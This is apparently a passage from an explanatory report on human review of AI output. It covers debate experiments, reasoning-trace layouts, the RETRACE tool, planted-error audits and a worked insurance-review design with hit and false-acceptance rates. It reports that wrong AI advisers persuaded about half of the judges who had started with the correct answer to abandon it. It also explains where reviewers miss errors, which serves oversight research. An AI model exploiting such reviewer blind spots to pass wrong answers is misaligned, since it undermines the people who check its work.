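A reviewer who reads only the case for an answer has to think of the objections alone. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, reviewers accepted wrong answers least often when they also saw a case against the answer. Debate goes further by having two AI systems respond to each other while a person judges. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, on the theory that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

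*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compares debate with a single AI adviser. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, both before and after three rounds in which they could question the AI. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides with references. In the single-adviser condition, one copy argued for a side chosen at random.

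Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Based on the published breakdown, judges appear to have ended up agreeing with about 84% of the advisers who were right and 63% of those who were wrong. When the adviser was wrong, about half of the judges who had started with the correct answer were persuaded to abandon it. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views but only about 5 points for skeptics, which was not statistically significant.

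In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in the debates and, in the comparison group, acted as a single adviser arguing one side. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

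The 16-point gain overstates the advantage of debate because the debate group started lower. Its starting score of 41.3% is worse than guessing between two answers, so people who guessed again would have improved. The final scores differ by only 9 points. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give that difference a margin of error of about 15 points. The study by Rahman and colleagues is better evidence that debate beats a single adviser, because its two groups started closer together and judged 448 claims each.

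Both experiments made the single adviser argue for a random side. That makes the comparison with debate fair, but in ordinary use a model argues for its own answer. If that answer is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who accepts every answer will be right far more often than the judges in either debate. Reviewers should therefore know which side is the model's own answer and use the opposing case to look for exceptions, though neither experiment tested this arrangement.

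Debate could still be worth the effort if models become more persuasive. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when single advisers were, because wrong advisers gained more from persuasiveness than right ones. But Carro and colleagues point out that earlier results were mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when they had no such advantage.

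The main drawback is time. Judges in the COVID-19 study spent about 11 minutes on each claim, which is far too long for most decisions a busy reviewer makes.

### The layout of the reasoning

Displaying the reasoning differently adds no steps for the reviewer. Lim and colleagues compared six formats, and the four most relevant to a reviewer were:

- plain step-by-step text
- several attempts at the problem, of which the reader sees one that reached the majority answer
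- a plan followed by its execution
- a series of subproblems

Researchers planted an error in some texts and asked 50 people to find it. A "false alarm" is a report of an error in a text that had none.

| | Preferred overall | Found the planted error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority answer | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
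| Subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

Plans were the most popular format, but people missed more than 40% of the errors in them. Perhaps readers who see a sensible plan assume the execution will be sensible too. People caught errors nearly as well with subproblems as with plain text, so structure isn't always bad. They most often chose subproblems as the best format for locating errors, even though that format caused the most false alarms.

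The difference in false alarms is uncertain because it rests on few texts. The percentages would fit 2 false alarms in 26 texts for step-by-step reasoning and 5 in 24 for subproblems, so a few different answers could have changed the ranking. Every text had reached a correct answer before the researchers planted the errors, so the results show how well reviewers find bad steps, not whether they reject wrong answers.

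Plain text works less well when it runs to thousands of words. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses a second model to divide a long trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the solution. The reader sees a summary of each phase and can open it to read the original text. Unlike an ordinary reasoning summary, this keeps the full trace available, although the second model may label or summarize a phase wrongly.

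In a test with 18 people, the tool made traces less tiring to read and helped people describe the model's strategy. It also showed how repetitive traces can be. Verification or refinement made up 65% of the steps in a trace about a simple sales problem and 88% in one about the dates of a medieval war. A reviewer who could see this might read the solution carefully and skim the repeated checks.

The tool did not make people better at judging whether the answer was correct. They were right in 17 of 18 judgments with the raw trace, compared with 17 and 16 with the tool's two layouts. The problems were too easy to leave room for improvement. The tool also did not save a significant amount of time, perhaps because people were still exploring it.

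### Arrangements borrowed from institutions

Courts and agencies have other ways to make people careful, but the evidence that these would work on people reviewing AI output is mostly indirect. One is to make reviewers write down why they approved something, as the Utah proposal would have required of judges. Participants acting as judges in the COVID-19 study justified their final answers in writing in both the debate and single-adviser conditions, so the study can't show whether writing helped.

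When reviewers write down their reasons, and what they are asked to write, would probably matter. Liu's judges benefited from writing before they decided, while the causal-inference specialists wrote after working with an AI agent and mostly repeated its arguments. A reviewer asked for a "reason for approval" can paste in a sentence from the model's explanation. That is harder if the reviewer has to point to the passage in the original documents that settles the case.

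Adding an opponent is the best-tested of the borrowed ideas, because debate is a version of it. But unlike the insurers in *State Farm*, an AI debater has nothing at stake, so debate experiments test whether hearing a contrary argument helps, not whether it helps to have someone motivated to find the best one.

Organizations can also have a second person review a sample of approvals. The closest evidence comes from Carro and colleagues, who combined the votes of several people after each had read the debate alone. Majority voting raised group accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving confident people more weight raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. This suggests that a second reviewer should judge the case before learning what the first one decided.

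A second model is a less certain substitute. In the same study, reading a debate made GPT-5.2 a more accurate judge. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, but the drop was not quite statistically significant.

Planting known errors among real cases would show directly how many mistakes reviewers miss. Airport X-ray machines do something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into scans of real bags. Lim et al. and Park et al. planted errors to compare texts or kinds of mistake, not to keep working reviewers alert, so the case for that use still rests on the analogy with airports.

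There is still a good argument for planting test cases among the real ones. If a model is wrong in 10 of 500 cases a week, a reviewer may reasonably stop looking for mistakes. Adding 40 planted cases, half of them with wrong answers, raises the share of wrong answers from 2% to nearly 6%, which makes checking more worthwhile. Telling reviewers afterwards which planted errors they missed also gives them feedback they might never get from real cases.

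### A worked design for an insurance desk

Suppose a travel insurer uses a model to recommend paying or refusing 500 claims a week, and reviewers can accept or reject each recommendation. Nobody has tested the following design as a whole, and all the numbers are invented. For each claim, the reviewer goes through these steps:

1. For the 50 largest claims, the reviewer reads the file and records "pay" or "refuse" before seeing the recommendation. For the other 450, the recommendation appears at once.
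2. The screen shows a short step-by-step explanation, and each step links to the policy clause or document it relies on. Any reasoning trace or summary that the developer provides is one click away.
3. Below the explanation, software lists the documents in the file that the explanation does not mention.
4. For the 50 largest claims, a separate run of the model makes the best case for the opposite decision.
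5. The reviewer accepts or rejects the recommendation, marks the passage in the file that settles the claim, and rates their confidence.

The links make the explanation easier to verify, and the design lists unused documents because readers are bad at noticing omissions. It shows the opposing case even when the reviewer and the model agree, since both may have made the same mistake. Deciding first and reading a second argument take time, so the design reserves these steps for claims where a wrong approval would do the most harm.

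To measure H and F, the insurer needs to know which recommendations were right. Each week it randomly picks 20 accepted recommendations and 20 rejected ones for a second review. The second reviewer sees the file but not the recommendation or the first reviewer's verdict. If the two reviewers disagree, a senior colleague settles the case. The table shows what the insurer might find after ten weeks.

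| | Total | Model wrong, in second readings | Estimated right recommendations | Estimated wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 4,400 | 8 of 200 | 4,224 | 176 |
| Rejected | 600 | 100 of 200 | 300 | 300 |

H is then 4,224 ÷ (4,224 + 300), or about 93%, and F is 176 ÷ (176 + 300), or about 37%. A manager who checked only the accepted recommendations would find that 96% were sound and might be satisfied. The manager would also need the second readings of rejected recommendations to see that reviewers were missing more than a third of the model's mistakes.

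The estimate of F is rough because it depends on only eight mistakes. Allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 23% to 53%. Second readers also make mistakes. If they wrongly objected to 3% of sound approvals, they would raise about six false objections in 200, so a senior colleague has to settle disagreements before anyone counts them.

Planted cases give a steadier estimate. Each week the insurer mixes in 40 old claims with known correct outcomes, 20 with a right recommendation and 20 with a wrong one, and the software blocks payment on them. Reviewers know that planted cases exist but not which ones they are. If they accept 70 of the 200 wrong recommendations over ten weeks, F is 35%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Some of the planted explanations should leave out an important fact instead of stating something false. If reviewers accept a far smaller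 share of planted errors than of real ones, the planted errors are too obvious.

The insurer should report H and F together. A reviewer whose bonus depended only on catching planted errors could earn it by rejecting everything.

These steps increase total review time by about half. If an ordinary review takes 4 minutes, 500 claims take about 33 hours a week. Another 8 minutes on each of the 50 largest claims adds nearly 7 hours, second readings of 40 claims at 12 minutes each add 8, and the planted cases add almost 3. An insurer that can't spare the time could drop the extra steps on large claims but keep the measurements, since without them it would not know whether the other steps worked.

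The insurer can use the same system to test whether the explanation helps, by hiding it on a random half of all claims, including planted ones, and comparing the halves. After 20 weeks, each half contains 200 planted errors, and the margin of error on the difference in F is about 9 points. If F is 35% without the explanation and 25% with it, the difference is probably real. But if H also falls, from 93% to 89%, then d′ is about 1.9 in both halves, and the explanation has only made reviewers more reluctant to say yes.
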